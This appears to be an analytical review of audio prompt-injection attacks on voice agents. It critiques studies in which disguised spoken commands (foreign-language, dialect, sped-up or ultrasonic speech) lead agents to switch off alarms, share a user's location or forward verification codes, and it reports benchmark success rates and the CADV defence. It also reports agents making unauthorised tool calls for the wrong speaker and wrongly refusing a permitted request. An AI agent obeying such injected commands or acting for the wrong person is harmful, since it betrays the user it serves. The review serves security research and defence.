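In 1959 Moray used Cherry's arrangement to play listeners an instruction in the ignored ear. *Attention capture by own name decreases with speech compression* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that 33 per cent responded when their own name came before the instruction. In later repetitions, including one by Wood and Cowan, about 30 to 40 per cent reported hearing their name. Wood and Cowan's listeners who remembered hearing their name had also repeated the other passage less accurately just after the name was played, so they seem to have noticed it at the time. The equivalent in the café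 would be a customer who hears her name, stumbles over her request and looks up.

Li and colleagues tested whether a sped-up name still attracts attention. Students in Hong Kong sorted words on a screen into animals and other things. Their headphones played the chatter of a busy Chinese restaurant, which they were supposed to ignore. Now and then a synthetic voice, slightly quieter than the chatter, spoke a name. Each student's own name came up ten times.

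| Speed of the spoken names | Students who reported hearing their own name | Delay in sorting a word when their own name played |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 37 of 37 | 110 ms |
| About 1.75× | 24 of 24 | 85 ms |
| About 2.6× | 20 of 24 | 44 ms |
| 4× | 4 of 23 | 17 ms |

The delay is relative to words that came with no name. In the last row, it is small enough to be chance.

These students noticed their names more often than Moray's listeners did, probably because they had ten chances and no other voice to follow. Those in the accelerated groups had also practised on very fast speech beforehand. Afterwards, Li and colleagues asked everyone to listen for names. At 2.6 times normal speed, most students caught their own name every time, so the four who never reported it during the task were probably too busy to notice it. At four times normal speed, the name itself was hard to recognise, and the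 typical student caught it only half the time.

A command that includes the customer's name could therefore catch her attention even at more than twice normal speed. Words she has just said herself may also catch it. In a further experiment, Cherry played the same passage to both ears with a delay between them, which he gradually reduced. Nearly all his listeners eventually recognised the words in the ignored ear as the ones they were repeating. The café customer might likewise notice a second voice repeating the name of her agent or map application, although Cherry's listeners had a whole passage to notice the match.

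People can also miss a conspicuous voice while following another conversation. In *Gorillas We Have Missed* (2012), Dalton and Fraenkel played listeners a lifelike recording of two men and two women talking as they prepared for a party. Partway through, another man walked across the scene repeating "I'm a gorilla" for 19 seconds. Most listeners who were following the women's conversation failed to report him, while most of those following the men's noticed him. The sentence was in plain English and stranger than any command an attacker would give a phone. A customer talking to her voice agent could similarly miss a stranger's voice, and would then have no reason to check what the phone had done.

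### When the listener knows the background language

Background speech is more disruptive in a language the listener knows. Van Engen and Bradlow reported in 2007 that native English speakers found English sentences harder to pick out when two people in the background spoke English than when they spoke Mandarin. *A one-man bilingual cocktail party* (2024) confirms the pattern using one bilingual speaker for both the sentences and the background speech, so the difference could not come from one voice being easier to ignore than another. Listeners who knew Mandarin also found English easier to follow against Mandarin than against English, but the change of language helped them less.

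A Portuguese command is probably easier for an English-speaking customer to ignore than an English one, as well as harder to understand. A customer who speaks both languages would find it more distracting than one who speaks only English. This evidence is indirect, because the experiments measured how well people heard the sentences they were following, not whether they noticed the background speech. It applies most directly when the customer is listening to the agent's answer.

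The evidence on accents is mixed. *The role of foreign accent and short-term exposure in speech-in-speech recognition* describes an experiment in which native English speakers followed English sentences better when the background speech was native English than when it was Dutch-accented English. Another experiment used Mandarin-accented English in the background and had the opposite result. The sentences in the first experiment made no sense, which may have affected its result. So it is unclear whether a dialect related to the user's own would distract her more or less than her own dialect.

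### Ways of testing comprehension

The most demanding test is free transcription, in which listeners write down what they heard. Researchers often score it as

score = content words reported correctly / content words in the sentence,

where content words are the nouns, verbs and other words that carry most of the meaning. *Using fuzzy string matching for automated assessment of listener transcripts* describes experiments scored in this way, in which Dutch listeners heard a different woman in each ear and typed out what one of them said, guessing where necessary.

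A listener's score does not always reflect how much she understood. Someone who hears "turn", "kitchen" and "light" but misses "off" has most of the words but doesn't know whether the light will go on or off. Someone else may write nothing because she is unsure of the exact words, even though she could tell the command was about a light.

Ratings are quicker than tests. Listeners say how much they understood, typically on a scale of four or five steps, but two people who understood equally well may choose different steps. Tang and van Heuven also favoured tests over ratings in their comparison of Chinese dialects.

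Multiple-choice questions can reveal partial understanding, because a listener who caught one telling word may rule out the wrong answers. They also give hints that a listener in a café would not have, and the scores need correcting for guessing, as with the dialect tests. On a two-choice test, a score of 70 per cent means that about 40 per cent of listeners knew the answer and half of the rest guessed correctly.

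In a discrimination test, listeners only have to tell two kinds of clip apart, such as speech and noise. They can do this without understanding a word, so the test is suitable for measuring awareness.

### Understanding that transcription misses

Carlini and colleagues concluded from transcription tests that people could not understand their most heavily distorted commands. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, suspected that these tests were too hard. They used Carlini's software to distort familiar phrases and simple sums in the same way, then gave listeners easier tasks in which a random guess would be right half the time. They recruited 100 people online for each of five experiments, and about three-quarters passed checks on their attention and audio equipment.

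| Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Which of two clips is speech, the original or the same clip reversed? | 70.6% |
| Is this single clip speech? | 62.2% |
| Which of two words comes next in the phrase? | 67.6% |
| The same, for people who heard the clip once before seeing the options | 69.8% |
| Which of two numbers is the answer to the sum? | 64.6% |

Adjusted for guessing, the last score suggests that listeners understood about 29 per cent of the sums. Some of their correct answers could have come from partial hearing, since someone who catches only "minus" can choose the smaller number and will often be right. Lepori and Firestone therefore looked separately at the sums for which this strategy gives the wrong answer, and listeners still got 67.8 per cent of them right.

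The percentages would be lower in a café, because these listeners knew that the clips hid English messages, had nothing else to do and could usually replay a clip. The phrases were also well-known sayings, and for the next-word experiments the researchers chose the 20 that earlier listeners had most often recognised as speech. But the results show that people who can't transcribe a clip may still have understood some of it.

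Commands to a phone are also fairly predictable. In another of his experiments, Cherry mixed two speeches made up of clichés, both read by the same person, and asked a listener to separate them. The listener could not tell which cliché belonged to which speech, but he seemed able to supply the rest of a cliché after recognising a word or two. The café customer might work out a command from a couple of words in the same way. Lepori and Firestone give the example of someone who hears mostly nonsense but makes out "9-1-1" and realises that her phone is about to call the emergency services.

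A similar test would suit semantic-confusion attacks. English speakers could hear a Portuguese command and then choose whether it was about money, a message or a light. A score above chance would show that they had picked up some of the meaning from names, numbers or words related to English ones. A person in a café has no options to choose from, so researchers would also need to ask an open question first, such as whether the listener had heard anything that would make her stop the phone.

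### Twenty listeners, five of them native speakers

In *ALIF*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) altered a speech generator's internal representation of the words to be spoken, then blurred the resulting sound. Commercial recognisers still transcribed the commands correctly, but a person heard stuttering that might pass for a bad connection.

Twenty volunteers listened to 32 English clips, rated each from 0 (completely incomprehensible) to 4 (completely understandable) and transcribed it.

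| Listeners | Average rating | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 native English speakers | 1.70 | 55% |
| 15 others | 0.77 | 88% |
| All 20 | 1.0 | 80% |

Three-quarters of the listeners were hearing a foreign language, but Cheng and colleagues take the averages for the whole group as confirmation that the clips are hard to understand. The native speakers made errors on only about half the words, and Lepori and Firestone's results suggest that an easier test would have shown that listeners understood even more.

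Poor English doesn't explain the whole result, though. In a second test with five commands, the non-native speakers gave an average rating of 3.68 to clips in which the researchers had only removed very low frequencies, so they could evidently understand such English commands when the speech was nearly normal. The disguise hid a good deal from them but much less from native speakers, who would be the more likely targets of an English command.

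With the same clips, the reported error rate would have been about 55 per cent instead of 80 if all the volunteers had been native speakers. The choice of listeners would affect the error rate far more for speech disguised only by its language or dialect.

### The volunteers and the Doubao phone

Liu and colleagues ran the only human study that tests semantic-confusion attacks while people are using a voice agent. They recruited 20 volunteers from their own laboratory, ten men and ten women aged 20 to 40, who all passed a hearing test. Each volunteer asked a Doubao AI Smartphone to check the weather and plan a travel route, while the researchers played a second command from their benchmark. Every volunteer did ten trials with each of the three families of attack, which makes

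20 volunteers × 10 trials × 3 families = 600 judgments.

The researchers held sessions indoors and outdoors. They describe the study as double-blind and say that volunteers did not know when an attack would come or what form it would take. They used only harmless commands to protect the volunteers.

The researchers recorded four rates for each family of attacks: how often the phone picked up the injected command, how often it carried the command out, how often the volunteer noticed an unusual sound, and how often the volunteer understood what it said. The paper shows these rates only in a chart and describes them mostly in words. Volunteers rarely noticed or understood the inaudible commands, which the phone carried out about 60 per cent of the time. Distorted but audible commands also often succeeded, though volunteers often noticed them. In the semantic-confusion attacks, volunteers noticed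 a voice more often than they understood it, and the attacks were still effective.

The attack is meant to produce this gap between noticing speech and understanding it. The gap also fits research on attention, in which people often know that somebody is speaking but can't say what about. For the same reason, a plain command in the volunteers' own language might also have produced a gap, and Liu and colleagues report no trials with undisguised commands to check this. If volunteers had understood 90 per cent of plain commands and 30 per cent of disguised ones, the disguise would explain most of the effect. If they had understood only 40 per cent of the plain ones, most of the effect would come from their being busy.

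Liu and colleagues also report no trials without an attack. Such trials are needed because an awareness rate otherwise mixes real detections with guesses by suspicious volunteers. In Lepori and Firestone's second experiment, listeners called 63 per cent of the distorted speech clips speech, but also 38.5 per cent of the reversed ones. The listener test in *AUDIOJAILBREAK* included silent clips to catch such false reports.

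These volunteers may have noticed and understood more than an ordinary user would. They belonged to the laboratory that was studying the attacks, so they had reason to be suspicious. Each of them also did 30 trials, and after the first few questions about odd sounds, most people would start listening for such sounds. Cherry thought it unfair to repeat his test of the ignored language on the same listener, and in his next series he used each person only once. The volunteers also made the same request every time, which would soon have taken little thought.

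Other features of the study could bias the rates in either direction. Liu and colleagues do not say whether they judged understanding by transcription, a rating or a yes-or-no answer. They measured awareness as noticing an acoustic anomaly, so a volunteer who heard a voice but found nothing odd about it might have answered no. They describe playback equipment only for the inaudible attacks, so the loudness of the spoken commands is unclear.

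They also give a single result for all semantic-confusion attacks combined and do not say how many of each volunteer's ten trials used fast speech, dialect or a foreign language. A volunteer might have understood all of the fast commands but none of the foreign-language ones.

### The missing languages

Liu and colleagues say they report sex, age and hearing because these affect how well people hear high frequencies. This makes sense for ultrasound, but for dialect and foreign speech, the languages and dialects the volunteers knew matter more, and the text doesn't report them.

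The researchers' university is in Hangzhou, where the local dialect, like Shanghainese, belongs to the Wu group. A volunteer who grew up nearby might well understand a command in Shanghainese, while one from Beijing would understand very little. If the foreign language was English, most people in a Chinese university laboratory would know some, but how much would vary widely. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2014) tested 60 native Chinese speakers who had never lived in an English-speaking environment in *How Noise and Language Proficiency Influence Speech Recognition by Individual Non-Native Listeners*. Even in quiet, their recognition scores ranged from 15 to 92 per cent.

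An average over such a group describes almost none of its members. A comprehension rate of 30 per cent could mean that every volunteer understood three commands in ten, or that six of twenty volunteers understood every command and the rest understood none. In the second case, whether a victim understood the attacker's commands would depend entirely on which of the two groups the attacker chose the victim from.

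This also affects how much the 600 judgments can tell us. Each family accounts for 200 of them. For a rate p based on n independent judgments, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is roughly

±2 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

If p is 30 per cent, the margin is about 6 percentage points for 200 independent judgments. But one volunteer's ten answers are not independent when they all depend on whether she knows the dialect. In the extreme case, where each volunteer understands either everything or nothing, the study has only 20 independent observations and the margin is about 20 points. The margin covers only chance differences between volunteers, not any bias from recruiting them all from one laboratory.

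### From separate rates to covert success

The attack succeeds covertly when the agent acts on the command and the user doesn't understand it. Liu and colleagues report how often each happened, but not how often both happened in the same trial. The separate rates give only upper and lower limits on how often the attack succeeded covertly.

Suppose that the agent acts in a share e of trials and the user understands in a share c. The covert successes are the trials in which the agent acts, minus those in which it acts and the user understands:

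covert success = e − (share in which the agent acts and the user understands).

The share in brackets is largest when the two coincide as often as possible. It can't exceed either e or c, so covert success is at least max(0, e − c). The share is smallest when the user's understanding falls as far as possible in trials where the agent did nothing. Covert success can then be as high as e, unless there are too few trials in which the user did not understand. So

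max(0, e − c) ≤ covert success ≤ min(e, 1 − c).

With hypothetical rates of e = 0.6 and c = 0.3, the agent acts in 60 of 100 trials and the user understands the speech in 30. If all 30 are among the 60 successful attacks, the user understands half of those attacks and the other 30 go undetected. If all 30 are among the 40 failed attacks, the user understands none of the successful ones and all 60 go undetected. These two rates therefore show only that covert success lies between 0.3 and 0.6, where the upper bound is twice the lower.

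If the agent's acting on a command and the user's understanding it were independent, the figure would be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The true figure is probably lower for accelerated speech, because the same clips tend to be hard for people and machines. Independence is a better guess for foreign-language speech, because the agent's performance doesn't depend on which languages the user knows. Liu and colleagues do not say whether volunteers could stop the phone when they understood a command. If volunteers could, the figure could approach the upper limit, because the attacks that succeeded would mostly be ones they had not understood.

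Reporting the rates for each listener would narrow the range, because the same limits apply to each person separately. Suppose again that six of the 20 volunteers always understand and 14 never do. Covert success is then zero for the six, and for the other 14 it equals the rate at which the agent acts. If that rate is 0.6 for everyone, covert success for the whole group is exactly 14/20 × 0.6 = 0.42, with no assumption about independence within a person's trials.

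If the researchers kept trial-by-trial records, they could count the trials in which the phone acted and the volunteer had not understood the command, instead of relying on the limits. Breaking those counts down by language background would show which users' phones the attack could control without the users understanding the command.

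## How often tested agents obeyed the injected command

The tests with volunteers used one phone and gave a single result for all semantic-confusion attacks combined. Liu and colleagues got separate figures for foreign speech, dialect and speed by running their benchmark, AudioAgentSecurity, on eleven audio-language models. The benchmark measured how often an agent obeyed a disguised command while its user was talking, but not how well people understood the clips.

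### The benchmark

Liu and colleagues took requests from existing tests of agents on phones, computers and web browsers, wrote more themselves and had Gemini 3 Pro produce variations. They then picked 200 pairs by hand, each with an ordinary request and a harmful command. The pairs cover smart homes, finance, media, software development, privacy, navigation, office work and system settings. In one smart-home pair, the user asks for more air conditioning while the attacker tells the agent to switch off the burglar alarm.

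A speech generator read the user's request and the injected command aloud separately. Software then altered the command in one of ten ways, made it louder and laid it over the request. This produced 2,160 attack clips, including 648 semantic-confusion clips (216 each for foreign speech, dialect and speed). The published success rates are all multiples of half a percentage point, so each model was probably tested on 200 clips per method rather than 216. With 200 trials, the margin of error is about 7 points for a rate near 50 per cent and about 4 points for one near 90.

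The models came out between late 2024 and late 2025. Google made four of them, OpenAI made GPT-4o-audio-preview, and Chinese developers made the other six, including three versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Each model received the user's request alone and then both voices mixed together, and could respond by calling simulated tools. Another language model, Qwen-Max, compared the two responses and helped decide whose instruction the agent had followed.

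### Foreign speech, dialect and speed

The table gives the attack success rate (the share of trials in which the agent followed the injected command) for four of the models and for all eleven together.

| Model | Foreign | Dialect | Speed | All ten methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 90.5% | 70.5% | 78.5% | 69.10% |
| GPT-4o-audio-preview | 82.5% | 53.0% | 37.0% | 49.60% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 72.5% | 71.5% | 62.5% | 55.55% |
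| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.0% | 25.0% | 16.0% | 26.95% |
| Average of all eleven | 72.36% | 56.18% | 42.32% | 49.37% |

Nine of the eleven models followed foreign commands most often and accelerated ones least often. This fits the research on comprehension, since a translated command is still clear, standard speech, while dialect and acceleration make the words harder for a model to recognise. Success rates varied most between models for accelerated commands, from 9.5 per cent for MiniCPM-o 2.6 to 78.5 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the only model that followed accelerated commands more often than dialect ones.

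The gap between foreign-language and dialect commands varied by developer. The five Google and OpenAI models followed 83 per cent of foreign-language commands and 51 per cent of dialect ones. The six Chinese models followed 63 and 60 per cent, so with them translation gave the attacker almost no advantage over dialect. The likely reason is that the user's requests were in Mandarin and the dialects were Chinese, and Chinese developers have more recordings of those dialects. If the foreign language was English, the American models would have had an advantage in understanding it. This is a guess, because Liu and colleagues name neither the dialects nor the language, but a different selection of models would clearly have changed the gap between the overall averages.

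Agents obeyed inaudible commands more often than semantic-confusion commands, which averaged 57 per cent across three methods. They followed 81.55 per cent of the DolphinAttack commands and 70.55 per cent of those sent by the benchmark's other high-frequency method. Distorted commands averaged 34 per cent, but rates varied widely by method. Agents followed 75.50 per cent of commands broken into pulses, 48.95 per cent of noise-like ones, 32.95 per cent of scrambled ones, 7.59 per cent of inverted ones and 5.77 per cent of whispered ones.

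Agents tended to obey more often when the alteration left more of the ordinary speech signal intact. A foreign sentence keeps everything that makes speech easy to separate from noise, while a whisper lacks the vocal cord vibration that makes a voice easier to pick out when somebody else is speaking.

### What happened to the user's request

The benchmark also measures the user-task completion rate, the share of trials in which the agent correctly does what the user asked.

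| Model | No attack | Foreign | Dialect | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 93.0% | 26.5% | 48.5% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4o-audio-preview | 83.0% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42.0% | 7.5% | 14.5% | 9.0% |
| Average of all eleven | 75.95% | 17.14% | 27.77% | 27.14% |

The café customer may therefore miss the command but still notice that something is wrong, because her route never appears. On average, agents followed the foreign-language command in 72.36 per cent of trials and completed the user's task in 17.14 per cent. Even if the attack also worked in every trial where the agent completed the task, at least 55 per cent of trials combined a successful attack with a failed user task. At least three-quarters of the successful foreign-language attacks therefore caused a failure the user could see. For accelerated speech, the same calculation gives a minimum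 of only about a third.

A failure is stronger evidence of an attack when the agent rarely fails otherwise. Suppose an attacker plays foreign speech during one request in a thousand. The average agent fails 83 per cent of the time under attack and 24 per cent of the time without one, so after a failure the chance that there was an attack rises only to about 1 in 290. A user in a noisy café would reasonably blame the noise and ask again, which would give the attacker another opportunity. With Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which fails on only 7 per cent of requests without an attack, the chance after a failure is about 1 in 96.

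In some attacks, the agent carries out both the injected command and the user's request, so the user sees no failure. For example, it gives her the route she asked for but also sends her location to a stranger. For Gemini 3 Pro Preview and foreign speech, the success rates for the two requests add up to 117 per cent, so the agent must have carried out both in at least 17 per cent of trials. These figures do not fit Liu and colleagues' definition of attack success, which is following the attacker instead of the user.

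The agent's reply could still reveal the attack to the user, though usually only after the agent has acted. In all eight example responses that Liu and colleagues publish, the agent names the harmful action, such as turning off the alarm or forwarding text messages that contain verification codes.

Agents often failed the user's task even when they did not obey the injected command. They followed only 5.77 per cent of whispered commands but completed the user's task in 22.55 per cent of those trials, a lower rate than with dialect or accelerated speech. It seems that the extra sound drowned out the user's request, or that the agent tried to interpret both voices and did neither task.

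### Are more capable models more exposed?

Liu and colleagues describe a "capability paradox", in which the models that are best at completing their users' requests are also the most sensitive to injected commands. Gemini 3 Pro Preview completed 93 per cent of requests without an attack and had the highest average attack success rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite completed 42 per cent and had the lowest. A model that fails at most of its user's requests will also fail at many of an attacker's, so Flash-Lite's low rate is no evidence that it recognises injected commands.

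Models that completed more tasks without an attack also tended to follow more injected commands (correlation 0.79 across all eleven models). Without the two Gemini models at the extremes, the correlation falls to about 0.51, which could easily arise by chance among nine models. The main exception to the pattern is Qwen3-Omni-Flash, which had the best completion rate, 93.5 per cent, but followed 45.10 per cent of injected commands, slightly below average. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a similar completion rate but followed injected commands 1.5 times as often.

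Flash-Lite followed 63 per cent of the foreign-language commands but completed only 42 per cent of its user's requests when nobody was talking over them, so it also fits the explanation less well than it first appears to. The attacker's commands may have been simpler, since switching off an alarm is easier than planning a route, or the judge may have accepted them more readily. Flash-Lite's low average comes mostly from distorted and sped-up clips, so its weakness gave little protection against clear speech in another language.

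Attack success is the product of two probabilities:

P(agent follows the command) = P(model makes it out) × P(agent follows it, once the model has made it out).

A more capable model should be more likely to make out the command. *Benchmarking Humans and Machines on Complex Multilingual Speech Understanding Tasks* (2025) tested speech models on recordings of two people talking at once, and larger models answered questions about the recordings significantly better. Most models did well with only one voice, so size makes the difference when speech overlaps.

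Whether the agent then follows the command depends on what its developers trained it to do. In *MSI-Bench*, Xiong, Shen and colleagues (2026) staged conversations between several people and a voice agent. In one test, a bystander made an unrelated remark while the agent was answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer still met every requirement in 86.5 per cent of cases, against 43.6 per cent for the weaker Qwen3-Omni-30B. More capable models generally handled the interruption better, which is the opposite of the paradox.

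But when Xiong and colleagues cut a conversation off before anyone had addressed the agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash still spoke in 48.2 per cent of cases. GPT Realtime 2.1, which had a lower overall score, did so in 28.1 per cent. Qwen2-Audio had the lowest rate, 5.7 per cent, but only because it was almost always silent; like Flash-Lite, it looked safe because of its limited abilities.

An attacker with full access to a model can remove most of the protection that poor speech recognition gives it. Chen and colleagues adjusted their hidden instructions by computer until the model responded to them, and found models vulnerable regardless of size or design. Models heavily trained to produce structured output, the form that tool calls take, were more prone to misuse tools. Such training explains more of this misuse than general capability does. An agent is exposed if it can make out a second voice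 and readily turns what it hears into tool calls. Developers can improve an agent's speech recognition without making it more likely to turn speech into tool calls.

### Distance, angle and overlap

In the benchmark, software mixed the two voices, so the commands did not have to travel through the air. Liu and colleagues also tested how well attacks worked when played through loudspeakers.

Distance works against the attacker. Without echoes, sound loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If the user's mouth is at distance d_u from the phone and the loudspeaker is at distance d_a, the attacker's disadvantage in decibels is

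20 × log₁₀(d_a / d_u).

If a user is 30 centimetres from her phone and the loudspeaker is 5 metres away, the extra distance weakens the command by 24 decibels relative to her voice. The loudspeaker would have to play the command at roughly the level of a shout for it to reach the phone as loudly as her voice. Indoors, echoes make up some of the loss, and the model may follow a quieter command. But Portuguese played at the level of a shout will attract attention even in a busy café, and the paper does not report how loud the playback was.

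Attacks generally became less successful with distance, though semantic-confusion attacks declined less than inaudible ones. Liu and colleagues also tested foreign speech on three further models, which they do not name, with one case per model at each of 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres. Ten of the twelve cases worked. One model did not obey at 3 metres but obeyed at 4 and 5, so distance alone did not determine the outcome. Even if the twelve cases were independent, they would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 55 to 95 per cent. They show that the attack can work from another table, and Liu and colleagues claim no more than that.

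To test the effect of angle, the researchers placed the loudspeaker half a metre from the phone and moved it in steps from directly in front to the side, testing each configuration 20 times. Average success across all ten methods fell from 69 per cent in front to 28 per cent at 90 degrees, though some combinations of model and method still worked about half the time. Success probably fell less for the spoken attacks, because ultrasound travels in a narrow beam while the longer waves of speech spread around obstacles.

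According to the paper, the loudspeaker in this test played the user's speech and the attack together, so turning it away would have weakened both voices by about the same amount. The attacker has a harder task in the café, where the customer speaks straight into her phone and his voice arrives from the side.

To study timing, Liu and colleagues defined the overlap ratio as

ρ = time during which both voices are speaking / time during which the user is speaking.

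The overlap ratio, ρ, is the share of the user's speech that the command covers. If the user talks for four seconds and the command covers three of them, ρ is 0.75. The analysis used 2,000 mixed clips on each of the eleven models, for 22,000 runs in total. As the overlap grew, attack success stayed level or rose, while user-task completion fell steadily, often to below 20 per cent when the overlap exceeded three-quarters. The attacker apparently doesn't need to wait for a pause. However, the overlaps were not assigned at random, and a command that covers more of the user's speech may also be longer, so the effect of overlap is hard to separate from that of length.

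Overlapping speech causes problems for agents even when no one intends harm. In *μ-Bench*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had simulated groups of people use a voice agent together. MiniCPM-o 4.5, a successor to the MiniCPM model in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, satisfied everyone's requirements in 19.39 per cent of conversations. When the speakers made the same requests but took turns, the figure rose to 26.79 per cent.

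### The missing plain command

The benchmark has no condition that uses the same commands in the user's own language, at normal speed and without a disguise, so we can't tell from the 72.36 per cent success rate how much translation reduces obedience. If agents would obey 75 per cent of such plain commands, translation loses the attacker almost none of his successes, but if they would obey 95 per cent, it loses him nearly a quarter.

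Amplification and openings worded as task updates also helped the commands, though neither disguises them. Average success ranged from 19.72 to 60.79 per cent across the six kinds of opening used. This 41-point difference is larger than the 30-point difference between foreign and accelerated speech, so the opening may have mattered more than the disguise. Liu and colleagues report no results for commands without an opening or without amplification.

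DolphinAttack can serve as a rough substitute for the plain spoken command, because a microphone converts its ultrasonic signal into something close to ordinary speech. For the five Google and OpenAI models, average success was 83.1 per cent with DolphinAttack and 83.2 per cent with foreign speech, so translation does not seem to have made the attack less successful. For the six Chinese models, the averages were 80.3 and 63.3 per cent. But the paper does not explain how the ultrasonic clips reached the models. Speech models usually receive no sound above 8 kilohertz, so the researchers presumably simulated the microphone's effect or recorded it, and either method could have changed the speech.

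*Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (Zhang, Hu and Sun, 2026) presents a benchmark that comes closer to a direct test. In each of its 400 clips, a user speaks first and a different, more distant voice then gives a plain command. The agent could call a tool, answer in words or stay silent, and silence was the correct choice. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed silent in 7 per cent of cases and Qwen3-Omni in 1 per cent. Kimi-Audio did best of the six models, at 14 per cent, but it was also poor at choosing the right tool when the user gave the command.

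An agent that did not stay silent may have answered in words or called the wrong tool instead of obeying the command. The voices also took turns, with a gap of 0.6 seconds. Still, a smaller comparison suggests that the change of speaker made hardly any difference. With 80 commands spoken close to the microphone, Qwen3-Omni stayed silent for 5 to 7.5 per cent when the user spoke them and 6.25 to 7.5 per cent when someone else did.

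In *Still Between Us?*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested voice models, including GPT-4o-audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, on recordings in which a second person interrupts the user. In their example, someone asks about ordering the new pasta and a companion says they should have the usual. A model may hear this as one person changing her mind. If so, an agent could easily mistake an injected command, worded as an update to the user's task, for the user's own correction and obey it.

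So agents would probably obey many undisguised commands from strangers too. The disguise would then mainly keep the user from understanding a command that her agent would have accepted anyway.

### From simulated tools to a real phone

The preprint omits several details that another laboratory would need to replicate the tests, such as how much faster the accelerated speech was. Liu and colleagues have put code and benchmark materials online, which may include some of these details.

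Liu and colleagues used AI models to help write the commands and to judge the results, which may have favoured some of the tested models. Gemini 3 Pro helped write the commands, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview followed them most often. The phrasing may have suited it. Qwen-Max judged three other Qwen models. The researchers warn that a judging model can be biased and say they checked all AI-generated material by hand, but they do not report how often people agreed with the judge.

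The simulated tools made some attacks easier than they would be on a phone. In one published example, the agent calls a tool built to corrupt media files, and in another it removes the limit on bank transfers with a single call. Few real products would offer either tool. A banking app would normally require a fingerprint or a code, but the benchmark has no such step. Sharing a location or forwarding a message, however, requires only functions that real assistants have, and Liu and colleagues got the Doubao phone to share a user's location.

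Real products also obey harmful instructions that arrive by other routes. Zou and colleagues ran the Doubao assistant on phone-agent safety tests without audio. It completed about three-quarters of the low-risk tasks. Attacks on the high-risk tasks succeeded about 40 per cent of the time according to the paper's summary, or more than 50 per cent according to its introduction. A deployed agent can therefore obey about as often as the sandboxed ones, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

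### Newer voice agents

No other group appears to have repeated the experiment. Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the Doubao and Qwen teams, among others, before publication, but do not claim that any company has confirmed or fixed the problem.

Lin and colleagues tested four tool-using voice agents newer than the benchmark's models, each in 408 sessions with two to seven simulated users. The users had different permissions, so a parent might have to approve a change that a child asked for. The researchers checked each tool call against the intentions and authority of the person who had spoken. The share of sessions with at least one unauthorised or misattributed call ranged from 21.81 per cent to 71.81 per cent, with the highest share for ByteDance's Seeduplex 3.0.

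In one session with five people at a restaurant table, Cameron, who had no permission to use any tools, asked the agent to read back the size of the party. The agent, Gemini 3.8 Live, mistook Cameron for another guest, Avery, looked up the reservation twice in Avery's name, and answered. It also wrongly refused to itemise the bill for a third guest, Blake, who was allowed to have this done.

Depending on the agent, between 39 and 62 per cent of sessions with exactly one unauthorised call still met all the users' goals. GPT-Realtime-2 met all the users' goals in 65.4 per cent of sessions, but did so without making any unauthorised calls in only 52.5 per cent.

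These rates show that agents released after Liu and colleagues' models still act on one person's words as if another had spoken them. They do not predict how often the same agents would obey a stranger's command in Portuguese, which no published test has measured. Nobody in these sessions was attacking the agent, disguising a voice or pretending to update a task. The agents were also supposed to serve everyone present, which makes it harder to tell who may ask for what than in the café, where only one person has any authority.

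## Defences and what they cost legitimate users

A developer can remove the stranger's voice before the model receives it, warn the model, refuse some kinds of speech, or stop the agent before it acts. Most of these defences also hinder legitimate users, including bilingual families, people with strong accents and anyone who uses a phone in a noisy room.

### Separating and comparing the voices

Liu and colleagues designed a defence called Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification (CADV) for situations like the one in the café. It checks each recording before the agent receives it and needs no stored sample of the user's voice.

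CADV begins with source separation. A neural network splits the recording into two tracks, and CADV treats the stronger one as the user's. It then compares their loudness:

r = loudness of weaker track / loudness of stronger track.

If r is below a set threshold, CADV treats the weaker track as silence and lets the recording through. Otherwise, a speaker-recognition network turns each track into a vector that describes the voice and not the words. The similarity of the two vectors, u and v, is the cosine of the angle between them,

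S = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge. A low S suggests two different people. Faint tracks give less reliable vectors, so the threshold for S varies with r.

A speech recogniser then transcribes the weaker track. Laughter, interjections and very short transcripts don't count as commands. CADV blocks only if its three tests find a second sound, in a different voice, that contains meaningful speech.

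The last test depends on the length of the transcript, not on whether the words are dangerous. Even a garbled transcript of a Portuguese sentence could be long enough to trigger it, so CADV can in principle stop a command that its recogniser transcribes incorrectly.

The table shows the average attack success rate for the eleven models with and without CADV. The last column gives the second figure as a share of the first.

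| Attack | Without CADV | With CADV | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign language | 72.36% | 29.00% | 40% |
| Dialect | 56.18% | 18.82% | 33% |
| Speed | 42.32% | 20.36% | 48% |
| DolphinAttack | 81.55% | 33.95% | 42% |
| Other high-frequency method | 70.55% | 2.32% | 3% |

CADV almost eliminated one of the inaudible attacks, but foreign-language commands still succeeded against it more than a quarter of the time, more often than any other attack except DolphinAttack.

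CADV blocks a command only if all three tests fire, which limits false alarms but lets an attack through if any test misses it. If each test fired on 84 per cent of attacks, independently of the others, CADV would block about 59 per cent (0.84³), close to its result for foreign speech. Accelerated commands may get past it more often because a shortened clip gives the speaker-recognition network less audio to analyse, or because the recogniser can't transcribe it. Liu and colleagues do not report which test missed.

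They also don't report a user-task completion rate with CADV running, and it isn't clear what CADV blocks. If it removes only the second voice, the café customer still gets her route. If it rejects the whole recording, she has to ask again, and an attacker could keep her from using her phone just by playing speech near it.

### False alarms where people are talking

Liu and colleagues measured CADV's false alarms on ordinary requests with recorded background noise from six places, 200 requests for each. CADV wrongly flagged none with noise from a station, one with street traffic, two with noise from a bus and three with noise from a park, a rate of at most 1.5 per cent. It wrongly flagged 28 (14 per cent) with noise from a cafeteria and 70 (35 per cent) with noise from a small meeting room where several people were talking at once.

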